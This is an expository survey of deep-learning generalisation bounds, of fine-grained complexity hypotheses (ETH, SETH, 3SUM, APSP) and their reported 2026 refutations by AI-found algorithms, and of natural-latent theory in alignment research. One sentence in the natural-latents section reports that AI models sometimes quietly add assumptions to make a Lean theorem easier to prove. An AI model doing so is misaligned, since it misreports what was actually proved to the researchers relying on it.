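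| Labels | Regularization | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Random cropping and weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | None | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | None | 100% | 9.78% |

Regularization discourages a network from memorizing its training data. Turning it off lowered test accuracy by only about three percentage points, so it couldn't be the main reason the network generalized. With random labels there was no pattern to generalize, and test accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The network still memorized all 50,000 labels, and training took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images and a thousand categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

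A bound that depends only on the class of rules and the number of examples gives the same value for the second and third rows of the table. To be correct for random labels, it must allow a gap of at least 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy. It therefore can't explain why the gap with true labels was only 14 points, even if the constants in the VC bounds were tightened.

The equivalence still holds. It concerns whether a learner can succeed on every distribution, including those with random labels. Photographs with true labels are a much easier case. The formalism leaves out the regularities in real data and the training procedure's tendency to find some rules rather than others among the many that fit, and both matter for the networks' success.

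Devansh Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorize exceptions. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described "double descent", in which test error rises as a model becomes just large enough to fit the training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows further. Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2020 that linear regression can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well when the noise spreads over many directions that have little effect on predictions.

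Other researchers used a different kind of bound. One approach measures the complexity of the particular rule that training finds, for example by the number of bits needed to describe it in a code chosen in advance. With 50,000 examples, a rule that takes 10,000 bits to describe has a gap of at most about 26 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A rule that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten categories needs about 166,000 bits, so its bound exceeds 100 points and is useless. Description length therefore distinguishes the two cases, which VC dimension does not. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a related method, called PAC-Bayes, to guarantee an error of at most about 16% for a network with more weights than training examples. The network's measured error was about 3%.

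Researchers disagree about how much of the old theory the random-label experiment overturned. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter constructed examples where no bound on the gap between training and test error can explain good performance if it must hold for every rule in a set at once, even if the set contains only the rules that training is likely to produce. Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that the random-label results are not mysterious, since PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds already cover flexible models that favour simple rules. Wilson seems right about the experiment, which refutes only explanations that don't depend on which rule the network learned. But these bounds assume that training finds a rule with a short description, which is much of what people wanted to explain.

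## Families of interreducible problems, and what happened when a hypothesis fell

Descriptive complexity gave theorists no new way to separate P from NP, and lower bounds are still very weak. As Chukhin notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the input. Complexity theorists therefore spend much of their time comparing problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B solves A by using a solver for B, so a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A, and if A is hard, B must be hard too.

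In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces in polynomial time to satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Leonid Levin independently proved a similar theorem. Cook's reduction also works for 3-SAT, in which the formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, each containing at most three variables or negated variables. A longer clause such as "a or b or c or d" can become two clauses, "a or b or z" and "not z or c or d", where z is a new variable. In 1972 Richard Karp listed 21 problems to which SAT reduces, and others have since added thousands. All these NP-complete problems reduce to one another, so either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none does.

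### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness ignores polynomial losses. A reduction that turns a formula with n variables into a graph with n² vertices is good enough to prove NP-hardness, but it turns a 2ⁿ lower bound for the formula into only a 2^√N lower bound for a graph with N vertices. To get sharper results, theorists needed a more precise assumption and reductions with less loss.

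Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the assumption in 1999. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time on some formulas with n variables. The strong version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, where clauses may have up to k variables. It states that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) time.

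The number of clauses was an obstacle to using ETH. In the standard reduction from 3-SAT to Independent Set, each clause becomes three vertices. A formula with n variables can have on the order of n³ clauses, so the number of vertices, N, can also be on the order of n³. ETH would then rule out only algorithms much faster than 2^(N^(1/3)).

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane removed the obstacle with the sparsification lemma. For any η > 0, it splits a k-SAT formula into at most 2^(ηn) formulas, each with at most a constant times n clauses, such that the original is satisfiable exactly when at least one of them is. The procedure branches on literals that many clauses share. Suppose a hundred clauses have the form "x or aᵢ or bᵢ". One branch replaces them with the single clause "x", and the other replaces them with the hundred shorter clauses "aᵢ or bᵢ". The hard part of the proof is showing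 that the number of branches stays below 2^(ηn).

Suppose ETH is true with constant c, but some algorithm solves 3-SAT in time subexponential in the number of variables and clauses together. Sparsifying with η = c/2 and running this algorithm on every branch would take about 2^(cn/2) time, contradicting ETH. So ETH is equivalent whether one counts only the variables or also the clauses. The graph for Independent Set now needs only order n vertices, so the lower bound is exponential in N.

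SETH also had consequences for problems with polynomial-time algorithms. The orthogonal vectors problem is to decide whether a list of N vectors of 0s and 1s contains two that never have a 1 in the same position. SAT can be reduced to it by splitting the n variables into two halves and writing a vector for each of the 2^(n/2) assignments to each half, with a 1 for each clause that the half-assignment fails to satisfy. Two assignments, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. An algorithm that took N^(2−ε) time would therefore solve SAT in about 2^((1−ε/2)n) time.

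### Negative triangles and shortest paths

All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the distance between every pair of vertices in a graph with n vertices and weighted edges. Textbook algorithms take n³ time. The APSP hypothesis was that no algorithm solves the problem in truly subcubic time, meaning O(n^(3−ε)) for some fixed ε > 0.

In 2010 Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams proved that APSP has a truly subcubic algorithm exactly when several apparently simpler problems do. One of these is negative triangle detection, which asks whether a weighted graph contains three mutually adjacent vertices whose edges have a negative total weight. Reducing this problem to APSP is easy:

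1. Make four copies of every vertex, in layers 1 to 4.
2. For every edge between vertices i and j with weight w, add arrows of weight w from i to j and from j to i, from each layer to the next.
3. Compute all shortest paths, and check whether any vertex's first copy has a negative distance to its fourth copy.

A path from u's first copy to u's fourth copy has exactly three steps, from u to some a, from a to some b, and back to u. No edge joins a vertex to itself, so u, a and b are different and form a triangle. If the edges have weights 4, −7 and 2, the path has length −1. The new graph has 4n vertices and no cycles, so a truly subcubic algorithm for APSP would also find negative triangles in truly subcubic time.

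The other direction is more surprising, because it uses a yes-or-no question to compute n² distances. The distances can be computed with about log n "min-plus products" of matrices, in which entry (i, j) is the smallest value of A[i,k] + B[k,j] over all k. To test whether entry (i, j) is below a number t, the reduction gives the pair an edge of weight −t and checks whether that edge is in a negative triangle with some k. Binary search on t then finds the entry.

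This requires an answer for every pair, while a detector finds one triangle at a time. Vassilevska Williams and Williams divided the rows, the columns and the values of k into groups of size n^(1/3), which gives n² ways to choose one group of each kind. They ran the detector on each choice, and whenever it found a triangle, they recorded the pair (i, j), deleted the edge between i and j, and ran the detector again. Each pair loses its edge at most once, and each choice ends with one run that finds no triangle, so there are at most 2n² runs, all on graphs with about n^(1/3) vertices. A detector that takes n^(3−ε) time therefore gives a product in about n² × n^(1−ε/3) = n^(3−ε/3) time, which keeps a third of the saving in the exponent.

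Researchers found a similar family around 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes n² time, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm takes O(n^(2−ε)) time for any ε > 0. Finding three numbers in arithmetic progression is equivalent to 3SUM. Finding three points on a line is at least as hard, because the points (a, a³), (b, b³) and (c, c³), for different a, b and c, are on a line exactly when a + b + c = 0. Nobody has found a reduction from the three-points problem to 3SUM.

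### The refutation of ETH

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm, found by its AI model, that solves k-SAT for every fixed k and even counts the satisfying assignments. With n variables and m clauses, it takes

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n/√(log n))

time. The fraction log log n/√(log n) tends to zero, so this is eventually less than 2^(cn) for every c > 0, and both ETH and SETH are false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean.

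Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. The clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃" have five satisfying assignments. Because both clauses contain x₂, one cannot count each clause's solutions separately and multiply. Replacing x₂ in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃ changes the count to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only x₃, so the count is the product of two separate counts, 3 × 1 = 3. This value and the slope, −2, determine the true count at T = 0. The full algorithm does this for large formulas, using higher-degree polynomials. Most of the work is in making the pieces small without computing too many derivatives.

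The new algorithm will not speed up any actual calculation. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version that achieves the stated bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

### Lower bounds without a premise

Most theorems based on ETH have the form "if ETH is true, then problem B needs at least this much time". They are still correct, but they no longer give a lower bound for B, which may or may not be hard. The reductions in their proofs are also still correct, but most go from 3-SAT to B, and turning a fast algorithm for 3-SAT into one for B requires a reduction from B to 3-SAT.

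Such a reduction always exists for NP-complete problems, but it may create too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that Vertex Cover, Independent Set and other problems in SNP, a class defined by the form of a logical sentence, now have subexponential algorithms. Problems whose solution must be connected don't obviously benefit. The natural way to express connectedness uses about n log n variables, and the new algorithm saves only a factor of about √(log n) in the exponent, too little to offset the extra log n. Lance Fortnow makes a similar point about Subset Sum and the travelling salesman problem in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

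Some researchers have already built new reductions to 3-SAT. Cluster Editing is the problem of deciding whether adding or deleting at most k edges can turn a graph into separate complete graphs. ETH had implied that this takes time exponential in k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives a faster algorithm by reducing the problem to 3-SAT in a way that converts any running time for 3-SAT into one for Cluster Editing.

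Other researchers looked for a weaker premise that would save the old lower bounds, and several suggested "Weak ETH", the hypothesis that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) time. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because n log log n/√(log n) eventually exceeds n^(1−ε). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proved that Weak ETH is equivalent to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990 and which is stated in terms of a formula's total length.

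Their proof uses sparsification again, now with η = n^(−δ), which shrinks as n grows. This gives about 2^(n^(1−δ)) formulas with about n^(1+Cδ) clauses each, for some constant C. Suppose C = 10 and an algorithm takes 2^(s^0.9) time on formulas with s variables and clauses. With δ = 0.01, there are about 2^(n^0.99) formulas, and each takes about 2^(n^(1.1 × 0.9)) = 2^(n^0.99) time, for a total of about 2^(2n^0.99). The saving in the exponent has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01, but any positive saving violates Weak ETH.

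A seemingly new hypothesis turned out to be equivalent to one proposed 36 years earlier. Most of the old lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. For Hamiltonian cycles in planar graphs, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) had ruled out algorithms running in 2^(o(√n)) time, and the 36-year-old hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) time.

Bounds that depend on logarithmic factors do not survive. In k × k Clique, the vertices form k rows of k, and the task is to choose one from each row so that all the chosen vertices are adjacent to one another. Trying every choice takes about kᵏ time, and ETH had implied that this is essentially optimal. The Satisfiability Hypothesis cannot rule out even a 2ᵏ-time algorithm. For k = 20, kᵏ is about 10²⁶ steps, while 2ᵏ is about a million. According to *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), the new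 SAT algorithms aren't known to speed up this problem in general either, so its difficulty is open.

### What became of the shortest-paths and 3SUM families

Earlier the same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had refuted the APSP and 3SUM hypotheses. It gave algorithms that solve 3SUM in O(n^1.9992) time and APSP in O(n^2.9995) time when the numbers are integers of polynomial size. An internal Claude model had found the key algorithm while working on a problem in cryptography.

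Theorists had already reduced 3SUM and APSP to a question about triangles in sparse graphs, to show that this question was hard. The question can also be stated as computing selected entries of the product of an N × D matrix and a D × N matrix, where D is much smaller than N. Claude's algorithm computes N²/√D selected entries in less time than it would take to write down all N² entries. It uses a matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, but skips the parts of the recursion that affect only unwanted entries. Because "reductions are also algorithms", as Alman and Vassilevska Williams put it, the old hardness proofs then turned this algorithm into faster ones for 3SUM and APSP.

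Every problem in the two equivalence classes gained a faster algorithm at once. For the APSP class, this includes finding a graph's radius and finding the minimum-weight sequence of edits that turns one labelled tree into another, which biologists use to compare RNA structures. But the improvements are tiny. When n is a billion, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, and the algorithms also have enormous constant factors.

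Problems with reductions in only one direction had a different fate:

| Problem | Known reductions | Effect of the new algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Negative triangle, tree edit distance | To and from APSP | Truly subcubic |
| Three numbers in arithmetic progression | To and from 3SUM | Truly subquadratic |
| Three points on a line | From 3SUM only | No speedup, but less evidence of hardness |
| Independent Set | To and from 3-SAT, with little growth | Subexponential |
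| Travelling salesman | To and from 3-SAT, with too many variables | No speedup |
| Orthogonal vectors | From k-SAT only | No speedup, but less evidence of hardness |

The loss in each reduction now matters more. When theorists used reductions only to show hardness, each one only had to preserve some of the saving. Alman and Vassilevska Williams save 0.00175 in the exponent for finding triangles of total weight zero, but only a third of this, about 0.00058, carries over to APSP. *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172* (2026) soon made the saving about seven times larger for 3SUM and more than nine times larger for APSP, partly by using reductions that lose less.

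The losses also make it harder to replace the old hypotheses. William Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), suggests conjecturing that 3SUM needs about n^1.5 time and APSP about n^2.5. Through the 2010 reduction, the APSP conjecture would not rule out even a negative-triangle detector that took only n² time, the time it takes to read the graph. The reduction would turn that detector into an APSP algorithm that takes about n² × n^(2/3) = n^2.67 time, which is slower than n^2.5. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also cite a proof that no "black-box" reduction of this type can keep more than a third of the saving. The equivalence still means that either all the problems are truly subcubic or none is, but now that they all are, it doesn't imply that their best exponents are the same.

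Researchers refuted other hypotheses in the following weeks. In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) also refuted the corresponding hypothesis about deciding whether k numbers add up to zero, for every odd k. The hypothesis is still open for even k, as is the conjecture that the orthogonal vectors problem needs about n² time.

### Resistance to attack as evidence

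Before October 2026, one of the main reasons to believe these hypotheses was that so many people had failed to refute them. The equivalences seemed to make this argument much stronger. Researchers in geometry, graph algorithms, string matching and computational biology had all worked on problems in these families, and a breakthrough on one problem would have carried over to every equivalent one. Researchers could therefore count the failures on any problem as evidence about all its equivalents.

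How much those failures should count depends on how independent they were. Suppose someone initially thinks that a fast algorithm has a 50% chance of existing and that, if it does, each of 20 groups had a 20% chance of finding it. If the groups' chances are independent, 20 failures reduce the probability that the algorithm exists to about 1%. If the groups all use the same methods, so that they all succeed or all fail, the probability falls only to 44%. Problems that reduce easily to one another tend to yield to the same methods, so the actual failures were probably closer to the second case. A proof that a problem was 3SUM-hard may also have discouraged people from working on it.

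Another reason the number of equivalent problems is weak evidence is that equivalents can be easy to produce. Brunner and colleagues showed that the Satisfiability Hypothesis is equivalent to the same lower bound for every NP-complete problem in a large family that Thomas Schaefer classified in 1978. A single corollary gave the hypothesis infinitely many equivalents, although nobody had made any further attempt to refute it.

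The refutations also needed less new machinery than decades of failure had suggested. Chan and colleagues' algorithm for 3SUM takes about five pages and uses a "trimmed" transform that other researchers had published in 2010 for a different purpose. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to modify matrix multiplication in a similar way, using other algebraic identities, and failed. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass found a self-contained, 18-page proof within about a month. Knowing that the hypotheses were false must have made these proofs easier to find, but short refutations had existed all along and a great many experts had missed them.

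Other evidence about the 3SUM hypothesis was mixed. Theorists had proved that 3SUM needs about n² steps in a model that can only compare simple sums of three input numbers, but the new algorithms avoid this bound by using operations outside the model. Theorists had also shown that about n log² n comparisons are enough if each may involve six numbers, and that a computer can check a proof of either answer to 3SUM in about n^1.5 time. Nobody has similar results for SAT or orthogonal vectors. In hindsight, these two results were reasons to trust the 3SUM hypothesis less than SETH, although SETH fell in the same month.

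The refutation of ETH doesn't contradict people's practical experience with SAT. All of that experience is with formulas that have vastly fewer than 2^131,071 variables, and at those sizes OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every assignment. The experience is still evidence that large speedups on ordinary inputs are hard to find, but it was never good evidence about whether the exponent stays proportional to n indefinitely.

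The belief that P differs from NP has support that the fallen hypotheses lacked. The first reason for it, in a document that Gasarch published with the November post but that dates from about two years earlier, is that many people have tried and failed to solve SAT quickly. Gasarch was more convinced by a second reason, that a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP, including those that nobody had thought to connect with logic. Gasarch regretted that no such theorem supported the hypotheses about 3SUM, APSP and 3-SAT. Weak ETH also lacks such a theorem, and *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) says that whether it is reasonable is open to debate among theorists.

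## Two definitions of a shared concept in alignment theory

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If someone asks an AI to protect a forest, the request only works if the AI has a concept that corresponds to the person's concept of a tree. But two models of the world can make the same predictions with completely different internal variables, so accurate predictions don't guarantee that the AI has such a concept. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concepts are functions of another agent's.

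Wentworth and Lorell treat a concept as a latent, an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain the variables it observes. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any small chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature accurately. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk give almost no information about those in a distant chunk. They call a latent with both of these properties natural.

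The theory has had two definitions of a natural latent, one of which lets the latent contain its own randomness. Researchers spent nearly 16 months trying to prove that the definitions are equivalent up to a constant factor. They had to withdraw one proof, and AI models wrote the one that worked.

### Measuring information in bits

The entropy H(X) of a variable X is the average of log₂(1/P(x)) over its possible values x. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a 10% chance has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average entropy left in X after learning Y, and it is zero exactly when Y determines X.

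Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). It is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. I(X;Y|Z) is the mutual information that X and Y still have on average once Z is known.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average of log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) when x is drawn from P. It measures how many extra bits are needed, on average, to encode an outcome from P with a code designed for Q. For example, encoding fair coin tosses with a code designed for 90% heads takes 0.737 extra bits per toss. Wentworth and Lorell state their conditions as KL divergences, but each equals a mutual information or a conditional entropy.

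### A guarantee of translation

Suppose Alice and Bob observe two variables, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of every combination of values. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable that satisfies mediation, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known. Alice's latent also satisfies redundancy if it can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if it does, it is a function of Bob's latent, whichever mediating latent Bob uses.

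The theorem also covers approximate versions of the conditions. Let M be Bob's latent, and suppose that I(X₁;X₂|M) is at most a, while H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are at most b. The uncertainty about Λ that remains once M is known has two parts:

1. Some of it would remain even after learning X₁ as well. This part is at most H(Λ|X₁), and so at most b.
2. Learning X₁ would remove the rest, which is I(Λ;X₁|M). Since X₂ nearly determines Λ, this can exceed I(X₁;X₂|M) by at most b, so it is at most a + b.

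Therefore H(Λ|M) is at most a + 2b.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips, independent given the bias, and Λ is the majority result in X₁. The average entropy of Λ given X₂ is only 0.058 bits, because the batches usually have the same majority unless the coin is nearly fair. The theorem implies that the bias determines Λ to within about 0.12 bits. Because X₁ determines Λ exactly, b is zero for X₁, and the argument above gives the tighter bound of 0.058 bits.

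Conversely, only natural latents carry this guarantee. X₁ is itself a mediating latent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. By the same argument, so is X₂. Bob could use either one, and Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if it satisfies redundancy. This half of the theorem is easy to prove because it allows Bob to use latents that explain nothing. If Bob had to use more sensible ones, a weaker condition on Alice's latent might be enough. Both halves assume that Alice and Bob divide the data into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. For many distributions, no natural latent exists.

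### The stochastic and deterministic conditions

Both definitions of a natural latent require the mediation error, I(X₁;X₂|Λ), to be small. They differ in how they measure redundancy:

- A stochastic natural latent has small I(Λ;X₁|X₂) and I(Λ;X₂|X₁). Once one observable is known, the other says little more about Λ.
- A deterministic natural latent has small H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂). Either observable nearly determines Λ.

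The translation theorem uses the deterministic conditions. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains that these conditions also make a natural latent approximately unique. The stochastic conditions can't do this, because adding noise to a latent doesn't affect them. Appending 100 coin tosses to Λ leaves the mutual informations unchanged but raises each conditional entropy by 100 bits.

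Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, since I(Λ;X₁|X₂) can't exceed H(Λ|X₂). When Λ is a function of X₁ and X₂ together, the two sets of errors are equal. The open question was therefore whether a latent with randomness of its own can have much smaller errors than every function of the data.

If all the errors are exactly zero, a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. The stochastic latent has the same distribution given X₁ as given X₂, for every pair of values of X₁ and X₂ that can occur together. One can therefore sort these pairs into blocks in which that distribution is constant. Either observable alone determines the block, and within a block X₁ and X₂ are independent. The block's label is therefore a deterministic natural latent with no error.

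This argument fails as soon as the errors are slightly above zero, because every pair of values may then have some small probability, which merges the blocks. In the example of two batches of coin flips, the batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information. The coin's exact bias has no mediation error, and its stochastic redundancy errors are about half a bit each, however long the batches are. But its deterministic redundancy errors are infinite, because the bias has infinitely many digits and no finite number of flips determines them all. The majority result has a deterministic redundancy error of only 0.058 bits but a mediation error of about 2.9 bits. Rounding the bias more finely reduces the mediation error and increases the redundancy errors. Proving the definitions equivalent requires showing that a good compromise always exists, even for data where the latent has no digits to round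 off.

### A bit copied with errors

Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Knowing X₂ leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X₁, so their mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A constant latent has no redundancy errors but leaves all of that mutual information unexplained. The latent Λ = X₁ has no mediation error, but it has a redundancy error of 0.469 bits because X₂ does not fully determine it.

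A random latent can do better under the stochastic definition. Suppose that when X₁ and X₂ agree, Λ matches them 17 times out of 18, and when they disagree, a coin toss sets Λ. Then X₁, X₂ and Λ all agree 85% of the time, and each differs from the other two 5% of the time. Because the three bits are interchangeable, all three stochastic errors are equal.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, given X₁ | Redundancy error, given X₂ | Total |
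|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Λ = X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Random bit, stochastic errors | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.271 |
| Random bit, deterministic errors | 0.090 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 1.028 |

No function of the two bits has a total below 0.469. If the four possible outcomes are arranged in a 2 × 2 table, a function that isn't constant must change value across at least two of the four sides shared by neighbouring cells, and each change adds 0.234 bits to the redundancy errors. Allowing a random latent therefore reduces the total by a factor of at least 1.73 in this example. If X₂ is wrong 11% of the time, the constant latent and Λ = X₁ are about equally good, and the factor is about 1.81. The best function switches abruptly from one to the other at this error rate, while the random latent can change gradually.

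### From a bounty to a machine-checked proof

In April 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors only two or three times as large. Four months later they published their own proof, with a factor of nine. It had three steps:

1. Replace Λ with a new latent, drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given X₂ alone. X₁ then adds nothing to what X₂ says about it, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. The proof bounded the other errors by a multiple of the originals.
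2. Improve this latent until no error can fall without another rising.
3. Show that if two values of the improved latent can occur with the same value of X₂, they must give the same predictions about X₁. Merging all such values leaves a function of X₂.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they had planned to try for the bounty but decided instead to work through the proof and improve its bound. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw, an incorrect bound in step 1, and spent several days verifying the error. Wentworth and Lorell then thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory.

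*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) made the step work by measuring errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the KL divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint, and it never exceeds 1 bit. But nearly all earlier work on natural latents used KL divergence, so the original question stayed open.

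In August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models, Lorell posted a proof in Lean. It shows that for any X₁ and X₂ with finitely many values there is a function f of the two, such that for every latent Λ,

I(X₁;X₂|f) + H(f|X₁) + H(f|X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁)],

with C = 1,771. AI models sometimes make a theorem easier to prove by quietly adding assumptions, so a correct Lean proof may not prove what its author intended. In this case another researcher had already written the conjecture in Lean by hand, and was able to derive that version from Lorell's files.

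Anthropic's Claude Fable soon reduced C to 698, and the latest posted proof has C = 96. The best possible constant is at least 1.948, higher than the value of about 1.84 suggested by Lorell's earlier numerical experiments.

The size of C determines when the theorem is useful. A constant latent always has a total error of I(X₁;X₂), so the theorem guarantees something better only if the stochastic errors add up to less than 1/C of that. For the coin, the stochastic errors of the exact bias add up to about 1 bit. Beating a constant would therefore take more than 10⁵⁸ flips per batch if C = 96, while a thousand would be plenty if C = 2.

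### Holding the mediation error fixed

The theorem bounds the sum of the three errors, so the function f can have a larger mediation error than Λ if its redundancy errors are small enough. One participant wanted a stronger version, in which f must mediate at least as well as Λ and only the redundancy errors may grow by a constant factor.

Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample that uses the copied bit. Let the latent equal X₁ with probability 1%, independently of the data, and be blank otherwise. This reduces the mediation error from 0.531 to 0.526 bits, and the redundancy errors total 0.0047 bits. The stronger version rules out the constant function, whose mediation error is slightly too high. Every other function has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, about 100 times the latent's total. Lowering the 1% probability makes this ratio arbitrarily large.

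A random latent can mix two functions in any proportion, which a single function can't do. The counterexample doesn't affect the theorem about sums, since Λ = X₁ has a lower total than this mixture. The counterexample also fails if f is allowed a fixed amount of extra mediation error, because the constant function then becomes acceptable once the mixing probability is small enough.

### What the theorem was supposed to unlock

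Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), the post with the flawed proof, describes the problem as a serious bottleneck and predicts that the result will be foundational for nearly all their later work on natural latents. They expected to largely abandon the stochastic definition. They also had in mind a use for the theorem in data analysis. The stochastic conditions are relatively easy to test, because they require only that each of three variables mediates between the other two. The theorem would imply that any three variables that pass this test are connected by a nearly deterministic constraint, which a researcher could then look for.

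Some of this was possible without a correct proof. Wentworth and Lorell wrote *Natural Latents* using the deterministic conditions in September 2025, when they still believed the flawed proof. Its translation theorem doesn't rely on the equivalence, so they lost only the assurance that the stricter definition was just as general.

The 2026 proof restores that assurance only weakly, because C is still large. The published follow-up has mostly concerned the theorem itself. Besides reducing C and finding the counterexample, researchers used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to more than two observables, with a factor that depends on their number. One of them called this work a fun challenge but didn't think it was particularly important for the wider research program.

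Nobody has explained the proof in a way that people can follow. Lorell declined to write it out in prose, calling it "not suitable for even impolite human company". When asked whether the proof was hard because a theory was missing or because the conjecture was unnatural, Lorell had no idea. Lorell and others hope that a proof with a constant close to the true value will be easier to learn from, and one researcher has promised to spend as long as it takes to understand one.

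Lorell would also like a constructive proof. For finite data, a computer could in principle find the best f by trying every function. But if X₁ and X₂ have ten possible values each, there are about 10¹¹⁵ ways to sort the 100 pairs into groups. Finding a natural latent in real data requires a much faster procedure, which the theorem doesn't provide.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single concept that all the observables share. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat proposed a more general theory called condensation, in which different groups of observables can share different concepts. Every non-empty group has its own latent, although most of these may be constant. Each observable must be an exact function of the latents whose groups contain it.

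Eisenstat gives such an arrangement a score for every set B of observables. The score is the sum of the entropies of all latents whose groups include a member of B, with each latent's entropy conditional on the latents of the larger groups that contain its group. It can't be lower than the joint entropy of the observables in B. A condensation has error ε if no set's score exceeds that set's joint entropy by more than ε, and it is perfect if ε is zero.

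For example, let a, b and c be independent fair bits. The observables X₁ and X₂ each consist of a and c, while X₃ and X₄ each consist of b and c. A perfect condensation assigns c to all four observables, a to the first two and b to the last two. The score is 2 bits for X₁ alone and 3 bits for X₁ and X₃ together, which equals the entropy in each case. Assigning a to all four observables would raise the score for X₃ from 2 bits to 3. The four observables together have no natural latent. Each observable alone would have to determine the latent, so the latent could contain only c, but c doesn't explain why X₁ and X₂ also share a.

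Condensation also guarantees translation between agents. If two agents have perfect condensations of the same observables, each agent's latent for a group is a function of the other agent's latents for that group and all groups containing it. A version for imperfect condensations allows some information to end up in the latents of neighbouring groups.

In March 2026, Gillen and Daniel C proved several theorems relating condensation to deterministic natural latents. Any natural latent Λ with errors of at most ε gives a condensation with error at most 2ε. The construction assigns Λ to the group of all observables and uses each observable as its own latent. The score for a set of observables then exceeds its minimum by the mediation error plus the uncertainty about Λ that remains once the set is known.

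In the other direction, one starts from a condensation with error ε and bundles all latents whose groups contain more than one observable. The bundle has a mediation error of at most ε, but it satisfies only a weaker form of redundancy, in which the observables still determine it to within ε when any one of them is left out. In the example, the bundle is a, b and c, and any three of the four observables determine it. With only two observables, leaving one out leaves a single observable, so the weaker form is the same as the ordinary one. Natural latents and condensations are therefore equivalent up to a factor of two in this case, and the proof takes only a few lines.

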